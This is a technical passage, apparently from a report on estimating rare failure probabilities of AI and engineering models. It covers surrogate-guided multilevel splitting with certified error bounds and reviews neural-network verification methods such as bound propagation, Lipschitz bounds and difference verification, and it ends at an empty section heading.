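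So E has to be well below 1/h, the distance over which the tail falls by a factor of e. For a normal score, the required E shrinks slowly as failures become rarer. At p* = 10⁻⁹, E must be below about 0.056 to keep the ends of the interval within a factor of 2 of each other. For an exponential tail, h is constant, so the same E works at every failure probability. Scores with a hard upper limit can require a much smaller E. If the score is uniform between 0 and 1 and failure means exceeding 0.999999, an error bound of 0.001 gives an interval from zero to about 0.001, which is a thousand times p*.

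Wagner, Latz and colleagues (2020), in *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models*, proved related results for approximate solutions of differential equations. If the approximate score is never off by more than E, the approximate failure probability differs from p* by at most the probability that the true score lies within E of the threshold. They consider this absolute error of limited interest when p* is tiny, so they also bound the relative error. For a normally distributed score, this second bound is roughly proportional to E times the threshold's distance from the mean when that product is small, and grows exponentially with the product when it is large.

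Some of their problems have no single error bound that covers all inputs, because the random coefficients of the equation can be arbitrarily extreme. They suggest cutting off the extreme inputs and accepting an error equal to the probability removed, which should be far below p*. The same reasoning applies to an error bound that holds only with high probability. If the bound E fails on a set of inputs with probability ε, the upper end of the interval rises by ε and the lower end falls by ε. With E = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the interval in the normal example hardly changes. With ε = 0.001, meaning the bound holds for 99.9% of inputs, the interval runs from zero to about 0.001. Gaussian process surrogates have this problem because their error estimates are probabilistic.

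A small enough certified bound usually requires detailed knowledge of the system. Bousquet considers the case where we know only that the true score changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance between inputs. Each true run then limits the score at nearby inputs, and together the runs give certain upper and lower limits on p*. After n runs in d dimensions, the gap between these limits shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d−1)), and no algorithm can do better under the same general assumptions. With 25 inputs, as in the heated plate of Cérou and colleagues, halving the gap would take about 17 million times as many runs.

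## How a certified bound decides how far to trust the surrogate

For a fixed surrogate, S − E and S + E give an interval that must contain the failure probability, but the interval may be too wide to be useful. In adaptive reduced multilevel splitting, Cérou and colleagues use the same two functions to guide the sampling. They run splitting on the surrogate and stop at the critical level, the highest level at which the surrogate is still accurate enough to lead samples towards true failures. They then run the true system on one input from above that level, improve the surrogate with the result, and start again. Each run of the true system is called a snapshot.

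The early stop is meant to keep the population out of tiny regions that the surrogate mistakenly scores highly. The critical level is typically close to the highest true score found so far, because the surrogate has no data above that score. A snapshot with a higher score usually lets the next run climb further.

### One round of the algorithm

The method works with any procedure that can turn an arbitrary list of snapshots into a surrogate S and a certified bound E. The user sets a maximum number of snapshots and a cost threshold c. Each round has five steps.

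1. Run adaptive multilevel splitting on S, starting from N particles drawn from π. Before each rise in the level, apply a cost test and a coverage test to the proposed new level. Stop when either test fails or when the level reaches L. The last accepted level is the critical level l.
2. Multiply the surviving fractions, as in ordinary splitting, to get Z, an estimate of π(S > l).
3. Choose one particle and run the true system on it.
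4. Add the result to the list of snapshots and rebuild S and E.
5. If the estimation phase has begun, add the snapshot's contribution to the estimate of p*.

The true system runs once per round. In ordinary splitting, it runs once for every step of every Markov chain.

### The cost test

The cost test measures how well π restricted to S > l would serve as a proposal for the true event S* > l. The measure is the relative entropy, which Cérou and colleagues call the log cost. For a target region inside a proposal region, it is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The probability of the true event is unknown, so they replace the event with the pessimistic set, which consists of all inputs with S − E > l. The true scores of these inputs are certain to exceed l. The algorithm estimates

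log cost = ln [π(S > l) / π(S − E > l)]

and stops when it reaches c.

Estimating the two probabilities only requires counting particles. Suppose there are 1,000 particles and the algorithm discards 100 per round. The hundredth-lowest surrogate score becomes the proposed level, and 900 particles pass it. When the algorithm subtracts E from each particle's score, 855 still pass. The log of the ratio between these counts, ln(900/855), is 0.051. If c is 0.05, this value exceeds it, so the test fails and the current level becomes the critical level.

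With 857 certain particles instead of 855, the log cost would have been 0.049 and the level would have risen. A threshold of 0.05 therefore allows up to 43 doubtful particles among 900. A threshold of 3 allows up to 855, so only 45 need to be certain. The strictest setting that Cérou and colleagues consider allows one doubtful particle, which here means c = ln(900/899), or 0.0011. They describe it as safe but slow.

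### The coverage test

The cost test concerns the event at the current level, but the sampler must also avoid leaving final failures behind. The inputs with S + E > L, which include every true failure, form the optimistic set, and the proposal region has to contain all of them:

{S + E > L} ⊆ {S > l}.

If the level l rises above the surrogate score of even one input in the optimistic set, the proposal may exclude a true failure. When E is the same at every input, avoiding this means keeping l at or below L − E.

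For a small constant E, the log cost is about hE, where h is again the rate at which the tail falls near the level. The cost test therefore fails roughly where E reaches c/h. The following values are for the earlier normal example, with L = 4.75:

| Error bound E | Threshold c | Critical level | Probability above it | Test that sets the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.19 | 0.014 | cost |
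| 0.1 | 3 | 4.65 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | coverage |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.57 | 0.72 | cost |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 4.74 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | coverage |

With E = 0.1, the population can rise almost to the final level under the looser threshold but stops below the median under the stricter one. With the stricter threshold, the sampler then keeps taking snapshots from ordinary inputs until E has shrunk about tenfold. In practice E varies between inputs, and a surrogate can be accurate near its snapshots but very poor elsewhere.

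### Choosing the snapshot

A snapshot can improve the surrogate or contribute to the estimate, and the input that would improve the surrogate most is rarely a random one. Cérou and colleagues therefore choose particle x with probability proportional to e^(τE(x)), where E(x) is the error bound at x and the user sets τ. A large τ favours particles with large error bounds, where a snapshot is most informative. With τ = 0, all particles are equally likely, as importance sampling requires.

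The experiments use only the two extreme values of τ, infinity and zero. At first τ is infinite, and the algorithm always picks the particle with the largest E. Once a set number of snapshots, either two or five, have turned out to be true failures, τ drops to zero and the estimation phase begins. Snapshots from this phase contribute to the estimate and still improve the surrogate.

This reuse is unusual. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) describes the common two-stage approach, which first fits a surrogate and then estimates the probability. Runs of the true model from the fitting stage generally can't be reused in the estimate, because they were meant to make the surrogate accurate everywhere. Cérou and colleagues discard only the snapshots from the learning phase.

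Without an error bound, one needs another rule for choosing snapshots. Gao and Karniadakis (2026), in *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*, use a neural network as the surrogate and note that standard networks don't directly provide reliable uncertainty estimates. They pick inputs from the current proposal that the network places close to the failure boundary and that differ from those already run. On problems with up to 100 dimensions, they matched the accuracy of adaptive importance sampling on the true model with substantially fewer runs of that model. Their rule replaces E as a guide to learning, but it can't show that the proposal covers all failures.

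### Restarting or bridging

A new surrogate breaks the nesting on which splitting depends. Some inputs that score above the level under the new surrogate scored below it under the old one, so the old population contains no particles there. The simplest remedy is to restart from π, which needs no extra runs of the true system but repeats all the surrogate evaluations. The alternative, bridging, searches the saved populations from newest to oldest for one whose region appears to contain the new surrogate's region above some level, and continues from it. The algorithm can check this containment only on saved particles. In a one-dimensional test, bridging roughly halved the computation for estimates with a relative squared error above 20% but made no difference for more precise ones. With bridging, any error in the saved estimate of π(S > l) also carries over to later rounds, whereas the errors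 of fresh restarts average out.

### The estimator and its proof

Suppose the estimation phase has produced H snapshots. Let Zₖ be the probability π(Sₖ > lₖ) of the region used in round k, and let Xₖ be the snapshot drawn from that region. The estimate is

p̂ = (1/H) × Σ Zₖ 1[S*(Xₖ) > L],

where the indicator is 1 if the true system fails on Xₖ and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose four snapshots come from regions with probabilities of 4, 3, 2 and 2 in a million, and all but the second fail. The estimate is then (4 + 0 + 2 + 2)/4, or 2 in a million. The surrogate affects where the snapshots come from and how much each one counts, but only the true system determines whether an input fails.

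This average is unbiased even though each region depends on the earlier snapshots. The proof considers each round separately, given the snapshots before it, which fix Sₖ, lₖ and Zₖ. If the region contains every true failure, a random draw from it fails with probability p*/Zₖ, so the round's expected contribution is Zₖ × p*/Zₖ = p*, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

The running sum of the differences between the contributions and p* is a martingale, meaning that its expected change in each round, given the past, is zero. Its mean therefore stays at its starting value of zero, so the estimate is unbiased. The round in which estimation begins may depend on earlier snapshots but not on later ones, because otherwise one could choose to start just before a run of failures and inflate the estimate.

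The contributions from different rounds are also uncorrelated, so their variances add:

relative variance of p̂ = (1/H²) × Σ (mean of Zₖ / p* − 1).

If every region is twice as probable as the failure event, the relative variance is 1/H, so 100 snapshots give a relative error of 10%. If every region is 20 times as probable, the same precision takes 1,900 snapshots. With a perfect surrogate and l = L, every snapshot fails and the variance is zero.

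The theorem doesn't cover a run that uses up its budget before the estimation phase begins. Such a run has nothing to average, and Cérou and colleagues count its estimate as zero. For a fixed total budget, these zeros pull the mean below p*.

### What changes with finitely many particles

The proof also assumes infinitely many particles, so that Zₖ is exact and each snapshot is an exact draw from its region. With a finite population, splitting only estimates Zₖ. Cérou and colleagues expect a small bias, inversely proportional to the number of particles. The estimate can also appear biased if most splitting runs lose a failure region, because even the average over a few hundred restarts may then be too low.

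It is still an open question whether the practical algorithm converges to p*. Cérou and colleagues say they have proved its consistency only in a formal sense. The proof by Cérou and Guyader for ordinary adaptive splitting doesn't apply directly, because the surrogate depends on random snapshots and each new surrogate changes the regions the particles occupy.

### Where a good guess of the error is enough

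The error bound is used in the cost test, the choice of early snapshots, and the coverage test, but only the coverage test requires the bound to be true.

Suppose E is only a good guess. If it is too small, the cost test lets the level rise too far, and the population may miss the route to the true failures. If it is too large, the algorithm takes extra snapshots at low levels. A poor guess can also waste early snapshots on uninformative inputs. These mistakes affect the number of true runs and the variance, but the proof still holds as long as every region used for estimation contains all the true failures.

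A guess that is too small can also make the coverage test pass when it should fail. The estimate is then too low, on average, by the probability of the missed failures. In the earlier example, timeouts have probability 10⁻⁷ and wrong answers 9 × 10⁻⁷. If the surrogate underrates wrong answers and the bound is too small for them, the estimate would again be near 10⁻⁷.

Coverage requires only that S exceed l at every true failure. This holds if the surrogate never underestimates S* by more than L − l on failures, so a bound on |S − S*| at every input is unnecessary.

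### Coverage as defined and as tested

The coverage condition applies to every input, but the algorithm can check only its particles. The test that Cérou and colleagues derive uses the ratio of the number of particles above the proposed level to the number that satisfy S + E > L. The test fails only if no particle satisfies S + E > L, which makes the logarithm of this ratio infinite. It therefore detects only the complete absence of the optimistic set from the population, although the coverage condition requires that no part of the set be left behind.

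The difference matters in the same example even when the bound is valid. E is then large for wrong answers, which all belong to the optimistic set. As the level rises, the algorithm discards the part of the input space that contains them. The test still passes as long as some particles are timeouts, although the proposal now excludes 90% of the failure probability. Cérou and colleagues argue that, with infinitely many particles, a finite ratio at every level implies coverage. This case is a counterexample because the ratio stays finite throughout.

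Taken literally, the test can also stop a run even though the surrogate is good. In the normal example with E = 0.1, an initial population of 1,000 contains a particle with S + E > L in only about one run in 600. In the other runs, the test would fail before the first rise. The paper's pseudocode compares S + E with the next level instead of the final one, which may be a misprint. In that form the test can never fail, because a particle with S above the next level also has S + E above it.

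A more direct test would check the particles the algorithm is about to discard and stop if any satisfies S + E > L. This needs no extra runs of the true system and would not reject a good surrogate merely because failures are rare. It would detect the wrong answers if the population contained one, but 1,000 draws from π include one in only about 0.09% of runs. No test on N particles can reliably detect an uncovered region whose probability is far below 1/N.

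Guaranteeing coverage therefore requires knowing something about E across the whole input space, as well as being able to compute a valid E at any given input. For example, if E never exceeds some known maximum, every level up to L minus that maximum is safe. Without such knowledge, coverage remains an assumption, even when the bound itself is certified.

### A one-dimensional test with a difficult surrogate

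Cérou and colleagues first tried the method on a function of one variable with several peaks and a failure probability of 2.18 × 10⁻⁸. The surrogate was a cubic spline, a smooth curve through the known points. They chose it because it tends to oscillate and create false peaks. The first spline used ten snapshots drawn from π. They set E to twice the true error, which makes the bound valid but is impossible in practice because computing the true error requires the true score. They used 1,000 particles, discarded 300 per round, and assumed that evaluating the surrogate takes one twenty-fifth as much computation as running the true system.

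The results depended strongly on the threshold c. The strictest threshold, about 0.0014 here, brought all the estimates close to the true value, but only after many snapshots. With c near 0.04, the estimates converged after about 70 snapshots, roughly a hundred fewer. With c near 0.06, over 40% of the runs returned zero however often the surrogate improved, while the rest became accurate after about 60 updates. Out of 700 particles, the 0.04 threshold tolerates 27 doubtful ones and the 0.06 threshold tolerates 40.

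According to Cérou and colleagues, too high a threshold concentrates the particles around unimportant peaks, so the snapshots refine the surrogate only there. The bound was valid in every run, so validity alone doesn't prevent this. The reported results don't show whether the proposal lost the failure region or kept it but gave it too little probability for any particle to reach it. Estimates of zero are at least noticeable, unlike the loss of one failure region among several.

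The surrogate alone did worse. Its estimate, the probability that the spline exceeds the final level, stayed well below p* as snapshots accumulated. The true score has a plateau at exactly the failing level, with a kink at its edge, and the spline oscillates around the plateau. Wherever the spline dips even slightly below it, true failures are classified as safe. Surrogate estimates fail for the same reason in Li and Xiu's constructed examples. The importance sampling estimate avoided this bias because its proposals extended below the final level and it used the true system to identify failures.

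For the two stricter thresholds, the method reached the same error as splitting on the true score with about a tenth of the computation. This advantage was larger when more precision was required or when Cérou and colleagues assumed a faster surrogate.

### Heat flow with four and 25 parameters

The more realistic test is the heated square plate, which has four or 25 patches and edges held at temperature zero. Each run of the true model solves equations with 5,101 unknowns. The surrogate approximates the temperature field by combining a few stored full solutions, starting with five and adding another with each snapshot. This approach, the reduced basis method, has a computable error bound derived from the heat equation. Héas (2024) provides the code and a heat-flow demonstration in *Adaptive Reduced Multilevel Splitting algorithm*.

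| Patches | Failure | Failure probability | Additional snapshots before convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | average temperature too high | 6.31 × 10⁻⁴ | about 10 to 20 |
| 4 | temperature too high at some point | 1.47 × 10⁻⁴ | about 10 to 20 |
| 25 | average temperature too high | 2.48 × 10⁻¹⁴ | about 170 to 200 |

With four patches, a typical failure has one conductivity about ten times lower than the others. With 25, most of the patches along the edge have to conduct poorly at once, so that they insulate the rest of the plate. The surrogate needs more snapshots in this case because it has to learn about this combination in a 25-dimensional space, and the combination's location isn't known in advance.

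In all three cases, the method needed about a tenth as much total computation as splitting on the true score. For the maximum temperature, Cérou and colleagues had only an approximate error estimate instead of a strict bound, but the method did about as well. The reference probabilities are averages of ten splitting runs on the true model with 1,000 particles each, so the smallest has a relative error of at least about 6%. The comparison also would not reveal a failure region that both methods miss.

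The reduced method saves much less computation than one would expect from the number of snapshots. A splitting run with 200 particles that discards 20 per round and takes 30 chain steps per copy needs about 178,000 evaluations to reach a probability of 2.48 × 10⁻¹⁴, whereas the reduced method was limited to 300 snapshots. Each update triggers further splitting, so most of the method's computation went into the surrogate. A faster surrogate would increase the saving, while using fewer snapshots would help mainly by reducing the number of splitting runs.

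For the average temperature, Cérou and colleagues set c to 3, fifty times the value that ruined many of the spline runs. At that setting, the level can rise until only one particle in 20 is certain to exceed it. The spline had false peaks that could trap the population, whereas the reduced basis surrogate apparently led the particles towards the right region even while its bounds were loose. A suitable c depends on the kind of error the surrogate makes as well as its size, which the user doesn't know beforehand. Repeating the estimate with a smaller c is a sensible check.

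### Matching the accuracy to the level

Cérou and colleagues take the current surrogate as given and find the level to which it can be trusted. Héas (2020), in *Selecting Reduced Models in the Cross-Entropy Method*, fixes the level first and then selects the simplest surrogate whose certified error bound is small enough for it. He does this at each stage of a form of importance sampling that improves its proposal in stages.

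Elfverson, Scheichl and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Multilevel Subset Simulation with Selective Refinement*, choose the accuracy separately for each input. They assume a solver that can reduce its error in steps, for example by using a finer grid. Suppose the successive error bounds are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64, and the question is whether an input's score exceeds 2. If the coarsest grid gives a score of 1.5, the true score is at most 1.75, so no finer grid is needed. If it gives 1.9, the true score could exceed 2, so the solver repeats the calculation on finer grids until the score is farther from 2 than the error bound or the grid reaches the target accuracy. Most inputs have scores far from 2 and need only the coarsest grid.

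Changing the grid between levels can break the nesting, just as updating a surrogate does. An input's score might exceed the higher level on the fine grid but not the lower level on the coarse grid, and the product of conditional probabilities would no longer equal the failure probability. Elfverson and colleagues prevent this by separating consecutive levels by at least the sum of the two error bounds. With bounds of 1/4 and 1/16, the gap has to be at least 5/16. If the fine-grid score exceeds a higher level of 2, the true score exceeds 2 − 1/16 and the coarse-grid score exceeds 2 − 5/16, so the input also passes the lower level. They prove that this spacing also works with selective refinement.

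The error bounds thus determine the levels in advance, whereas ordinary adaptive splitting chooses them from the particles. As the grids become finer, the gaps between levels shrink and the last conditional probabilities approach one. Estimating a probability near one takes few samples, so the method uses the finest grid very little.

Elfverson and colleagues tested this on groundwater flow through rock with random permeability, where the failure probability was about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. The full method used the finest grid for only about 15 of some 13,300 samples in a run, compared with about 750 of 14,400 when they used selective refinement but kept the same target accuracy at every level. At a relative error of 25%, the full method needed less than a sixtieth of the computation of standard subset simulation, which solved every sample to full accuracy. It needed less than a tenth of the computation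 of subset simulation with selective refinement alone.

The sixtyfold gain rests on a theoretical estimate of how quickly the work grows with the number of unknowns. They say the growth is often slower in practice, in which case the gain is about twentyfold. The nesting proof requires the error bounds to hold for practically every input. In the groundwater test, they estimated the error by comparing solutions on two grids. This assumption did not hold uniformly there, but the method still performed well.

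Their method's final estimate is the failure probability of its most accurate approximation. It does not use separate runs of a true system to correct the remaining error, whereas Cérou and colleagues use snapshots to do so. It also needs a solver that can reduce its error on a single input by a known amount, while adaptive reduced multilevel splitting needs only a surrogate and a bound that improve as snapshots accumulate.

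## Whether a neural network can be given a certified error bound

The heated plate of Cérou and colleagues has a certified bound because its temperatures solve a known equation. For a plate with conductivities x, the true model solves A(x)u = b. Here u lists the 5,101 unknown temperatures, A(x) is a matrix that depends on the conductivities, and b describes the heating. The surrogate proposes an approximate solution v. Putting v into the equation leaves a residual, r = b − A(x)v, which is zero only if v is exact. Since b equals A(x)u, the residual equals A(x)(u − v), the unknown error times a known matrix. If A(x) multiplies the size of every vector by at least α(x), called the stability constant, then

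size of the error ≤ size of the residual / α(x).

The right-hand side can be computed without solving the full system. Suppose the equation is 0.5u = 1 and the surrogate predicts u = 1.9. The residual is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and dividing by 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.1. The true solution is 2, so the actual error equals the bound. If the coefficient were 0.001, the same residual would give a bound of 50.

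For the plate, the lowest patch conductivity can serve as α(x) if we measure errors by their temperature gradients. Plates overheat when they conduct poorly, so the bound is hardest to tighten for the plates that fail. The last step converts an error in the temperature field into an error in the score. For a field that is zero along the edges of the square, the average temperature is at most the size of the gradient divided by 3.14. The peak temperature has no such limit, because a narrow spike can be very tall and still add little to the gradient measure, so Cérou and colleagues had only a rough error estimate for the peak.

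The bound also takes little computation. A(x) is a sum of fixed matrices, one per patch, each multiplied by that patch's conductivity. The computer can therefore calculate most of the products once per snapshot. After that, the work per input depends on the number of stored solutions, not on the 5,101 unknowns.

A trained network offers no comparable shortcut. One can write it as a set of equations, each setting one layer's output equal to a fixed function of the previous layer's output. A surrogate could guess all these outputs and compute a residual for each layer. But computing the residuals takes the same matrix multiplications as running the network, and the nonlinear functions between layers make it impossible to compute the products in advance. The stability constant is also poor, because an error in an early layer can grow in every later one. Certifying a network therefore requires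 other knowledge about it.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation computes limits on a network's output for a whole region of inputs at once. For example, a network with one input x between −1 and 1 might compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Its output is |x|, which never exceeds 1. The simplest form of the method bounds each of the two neurons between 0 and 1, then adds these bounds to get an upper limit of 2. This limit is valid but loose, because the two neurons can't both equal 1 for the same x.

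Linear bound propagation tracks how each neuron depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds shows that ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1, which is its exact maximum. In larger networks a gap remains between the bound and the true maximum, and branch and bound reduces it by splitting the region according to whether a neuron's input is positive or negative. On each side of the split, that neuron is exactly linear. Enough splits give the exact answer for a ReLU network, but m neurons whose inputs could have either sign can produce up to 2ᵐ pieces, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 neurons.

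This method can supply the surrogate S and error bound E that reduced splitting needs. One pass over a region gives two linear functions of x, one proved to lie below the network's output throughout the region and one proved to lie above it. Their midpoint can serve as S and half the gap between them as E. Evaluating S and E takes far less work than running the network. However, the gap usually widens quickly as the region grows, which loosens the error bound.

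*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of α,β-CROWN, the winning program in an annual competition for such proofs. The program combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It proves a property or finds a counterexample, unless it runs out of time.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Region covered | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
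|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | all states within fixed limits | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Classifiers of encoded sentences | 4,000 | 30 | rewordings of one sentence | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | slight changes to one image | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | changes to one image | 17 | 1 | 0 |

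The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The program settled all 18 questions about VGG16, some of which allowed changes to only a single pixel, but only 62.5% of the questions about transformers nearly 2,000 times smaller. Attention, which combines information from different positions in a transformer's input, involves products and exponentials that are harder to enclose between straight lines. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer task, had also left out the easiest cases and those where an attack succeeded. In the sentence task, a language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input.

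*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN came first again, among 13 programs. Two researchers built the second-placed program, vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding agent. The VGG16 and vision transformer tasks used networks of the same sizes as the year before.

For estimating p*, the size of the input region a proof covers matters more than the size of the network. Each transformer proof allows 3,072 colour values to change by up to 1/255 of their range in either direction. This region is about 10⁻⁶⁴⁶⁸ of the space of possible images, so no practical number of such proofs could cover the whole space. Only the controller certificates cover every input in a realistic domain, and those controllers have at most six inputs.

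Computer arithmetic adds a smaller problem. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the network's own calculations are rounded. The 2025 organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. When they accepted violations within a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, they counted 58 results as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, up from 7. That count excludes one program that doesn't attempt strict proofs. A certified E therefore needs a margin for rounding.

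### Bounding a probability directly

Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, use branch and bound to limit a probability instead of a worst case. They check whether a network with random input behaves correctly with at least a given probability. The method computes linear bounds on the output and the probability that each bound is positive. This gives lower and upper limits on the probability of correct behaviour, just as S − E and S + E do for the probability of failure. The method then splits the piece of input space with the widest gap between its limits, recomputes the bounds on both halves, and adds up the limits over all pieces. It repeats this until the totals are tight enough to determine whether the network meets the required probability.

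There is a proof that the method is never wrong and always finishes for ReLU networks, provided that it computes the probability of each piece exactly. The version used in the experiments estimates these probabilities by sampling, so its answers are not strict proofs, but they had a statistical confidence above 99.99% on nearly all problems.

The tests checked whether a correctly classified image would stay correctly classified at least 95% of the time under slight random noise, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. For fully connected networks that read handwritten digits, with ten hidden layers, the better of two versions settled 97% of the cases with 256 neurons per layer and 57% with 1,024. For the hardest image networks, which had four convolutional layers, it settled a third.

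Certifying a bound on a rare failure probability is much harder. To show that a network is correct 95% of the time, the method can leave pieces undecided as long as their probability and that of the known failures add up to no more than 5%. To show that p* is below 10⁻⁶, that total must be below 10⁻⁶. The method also needs a bounded input region, so it must cut off extreme values of normally distributed noise, but this need not add much to the upper limit. With 784 noisy pixels, a box that leaves out a probability of 10⁻⁸ is only about one and a half times as wide as one that leaves out 1%.

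### Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz bound K for the network limits how much its score can change per unit of distance between inputs. If the surrogate returns the score from one run at x₀ for every input x, then E(x) = K × (distance from x to x₀) is a certified bound on its error.

The usual way to find K is to multiply together each layer's largest stretching factor. In the |x| network, the first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which is √2 times as long. ReLU never increases a distance, so its factor is 1. The last layer adds the two numbers, which can increase a distance by another factor of √2. The product is 2, although |x| never changes faster than x. Stacking ten copies of this network still gives |x|, but the bound doubles with each copy and reaches 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

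Finding the smallest valid Lipschitz constant K is computationally hard, and standard self-attention has no finite K over all inputs. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) therefore modified the architecture and, throughout training, limited how much each weight matrix could stretch its input. Their two-million-parameter transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the next token of Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy.

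The loss of accuracy was much larger for internet text. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required letting the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. With that bound, keeping E below 0.07, as the earlier normal example required, would take a snapshot within about 10⁻²⁶⁵ of every input.

The model behaved far better than this bound suggests. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Almost all of the 10²⁶⁴ may therefore come from multiplying worst cases that never occur together. But the measurement covers only that batch, so it can't replace the bound.

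Small Lipschitz constants are more practical for small networks. Newhouse and colleagues trained two image classifiers to the same accuracy of about 45%, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,619. The classifier with the smaller bound was more resistant to deliberately altered images. This approach can't certify an existing model because the network has to be trained under the constraint.

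A tighter K would not solve the problem of distance. Bousquet showed that the number of runs needed to bound p* in this way grows very quickly with the number of inputs. He writes that the only known deterministic bounds on p* depend on geometric conditions such as this one, which are hard to check for a real system. Choosing a surrogate that meets these conditions is easier, but it doesn't show that the true score meets them too.

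Another such condition is monotonicity, meaning that the score never falls when an input rises. One safe run then shows that every run whose inputs are all equal or lower is also safe. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a safe run with every input at 0.9 shows that 81% of the input space is safe when there are two inputs, but only 7% when there are 25. Monotonicity makes sense for an estimate of a machine part's remaining life, which shouldn't rise as wear increases, but it is hard to see what it would mean for a language model's prompt.

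### Comparing a network with a compressed copy

A compressed copy of the network is a natural surrogate, and engineers routinely make one by rounding the weights or removing some neurons. Difference verification tries to prove a bound on |S − S*|, the gap between the outputs of the two networks.

Bounding each network's output separately gives a loose bound on the difference between them. Suppose the original network computes ReLU(1.01x) for x between −1 and 1, and its copy rounds the weight to 1. The original's output lies between 0 and 1.01 and the copy's between 0 and 1, so separate bounds allow a difference of up to 1.01. Bounding the difference directly lowers that limit to 0.01, because the two values differ by 0.01x before the ReLU, and ReLU never increases a difference.

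Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) developed this idea in *ReluDiff*, which carries the differences between matching neurons forward from layer to layer. They compared networks with copies that stored each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. The networks were designed to avoid aircraft collisions or to recognise digits or human activities, and the largest had a few thousand neurons. The results are proven, but each covers only a limited region of inputs.

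These limits also loosen as the network gets deeper. If rounding adds an error of 0.001 in every layer and each layer can double the error it receives, the limit after ten layers is 0.001 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 1. The method also works best when every neuron in the copy has a counterpart in the original. Halving the number of bits preserves this match but saves only part of the computation. A surrogate many times faster needs far fewer neurons, and these have no obvious counterparts in the original.

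One task in the verification competition is to check whether a very fast surrogate stays within a stated margin of error of a neural network. The network has 203,000 parameters and steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A second network generates the images, so the combined system has only four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for the surroundings. The surrogate is a set of linear functions, each valid in its own region. Kaulen and colleagues report that six of the seven programs settled all 60 cases, proving the margin in 59 and refuting it in one.

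This is a neural network with a certified S and E in the sense of Cérou and colleagues, at least in the regions tested. Certifying it is feasible because it has only four inputs. Dividing each input's range into ten parts gives 10,000 regions for four inputs and 10²⁵ for 25. Tools for comparing networks are still developing. The competition's format couldn't express properties involving several networks until 2026, when Ladner and colleagues introduced a version that can.

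### Proofs and estimates from a network's structure

The methods so far use almost no knowledge of what the network has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use such knowledge to shorten proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained one-layer transformers to output the largest number in a short list. The simplest proof of a model's accuracy runs it on every possible list, or 16.8 million runs for lists of four numbers between 0 and 63. A shorter proof uses an account of how the model works, for example that attention concentrates on the largest number, and bounds the effect of everything the account leaves out.

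"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tests 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Each proof gives a lower bound on accuracy over all inputs. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds, and a more faithful account of the mechanism gave tighter ones. The main difficulty was small errors in the weights with no apparent pattern, which a short proof has to assume all add up in the worst direction. If failure means a wrong answer, a proof of 99% accuracy shows only that p* is at most 1%, so the bounds would have to be far tighter to help with rare failures.

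Treating the unexplained part as random instead of worst-case gives better numbers, but they are estimates, not proofs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) studies fully connected networks with random weights, as they are before training. Its algorithm uses the weights of a particular network to estimate that network's average output over normally distributed inputs, without running any input through it.

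The algorithm describes the values in each layer by their means, their covariances and a limited set of higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution. It then calculates how the next layer changes these statistics. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ as n, the number of neurons per layer, grows.

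The method does particularly well on rare events. Wu and colleagues tested it on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, estimating the probability that a neuron in the last hidden layer exceeds 3. Their algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. For probabilities near 2 × 10⁻⁶, its relative error was below 30%, while plain sampling with the same computation would have an error of about 1,000%. The algorithm still outperformed the alternatives they tested down to probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

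This approach estimates p* directly and needs no surrogate, so it doesn't produce an E(x). Its guarantee is weaker than a certified bound because it limits only the squared error averaged over random choices of the weights. If the typical error is ε, one network in a hundred could still have an error above 10ε. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the main experiments used ReLU. Depth also remains a difficulty, as the most detailed version did worse than sampling at this width when the network had eight hidden layers.

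A larger gap is that the method, according to Wu and colleagues, has good guarantees only for networks at the start of training and wouldn't work well throughout training. They suggest treating the weights as a structured part, which training has selected, plus a random part. Finding the structured part may require a record of the training process. Their conjecture, which they call bold, is that with such a record, reasoning about the weights can always match sampling.

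### The hidden-trigger argument

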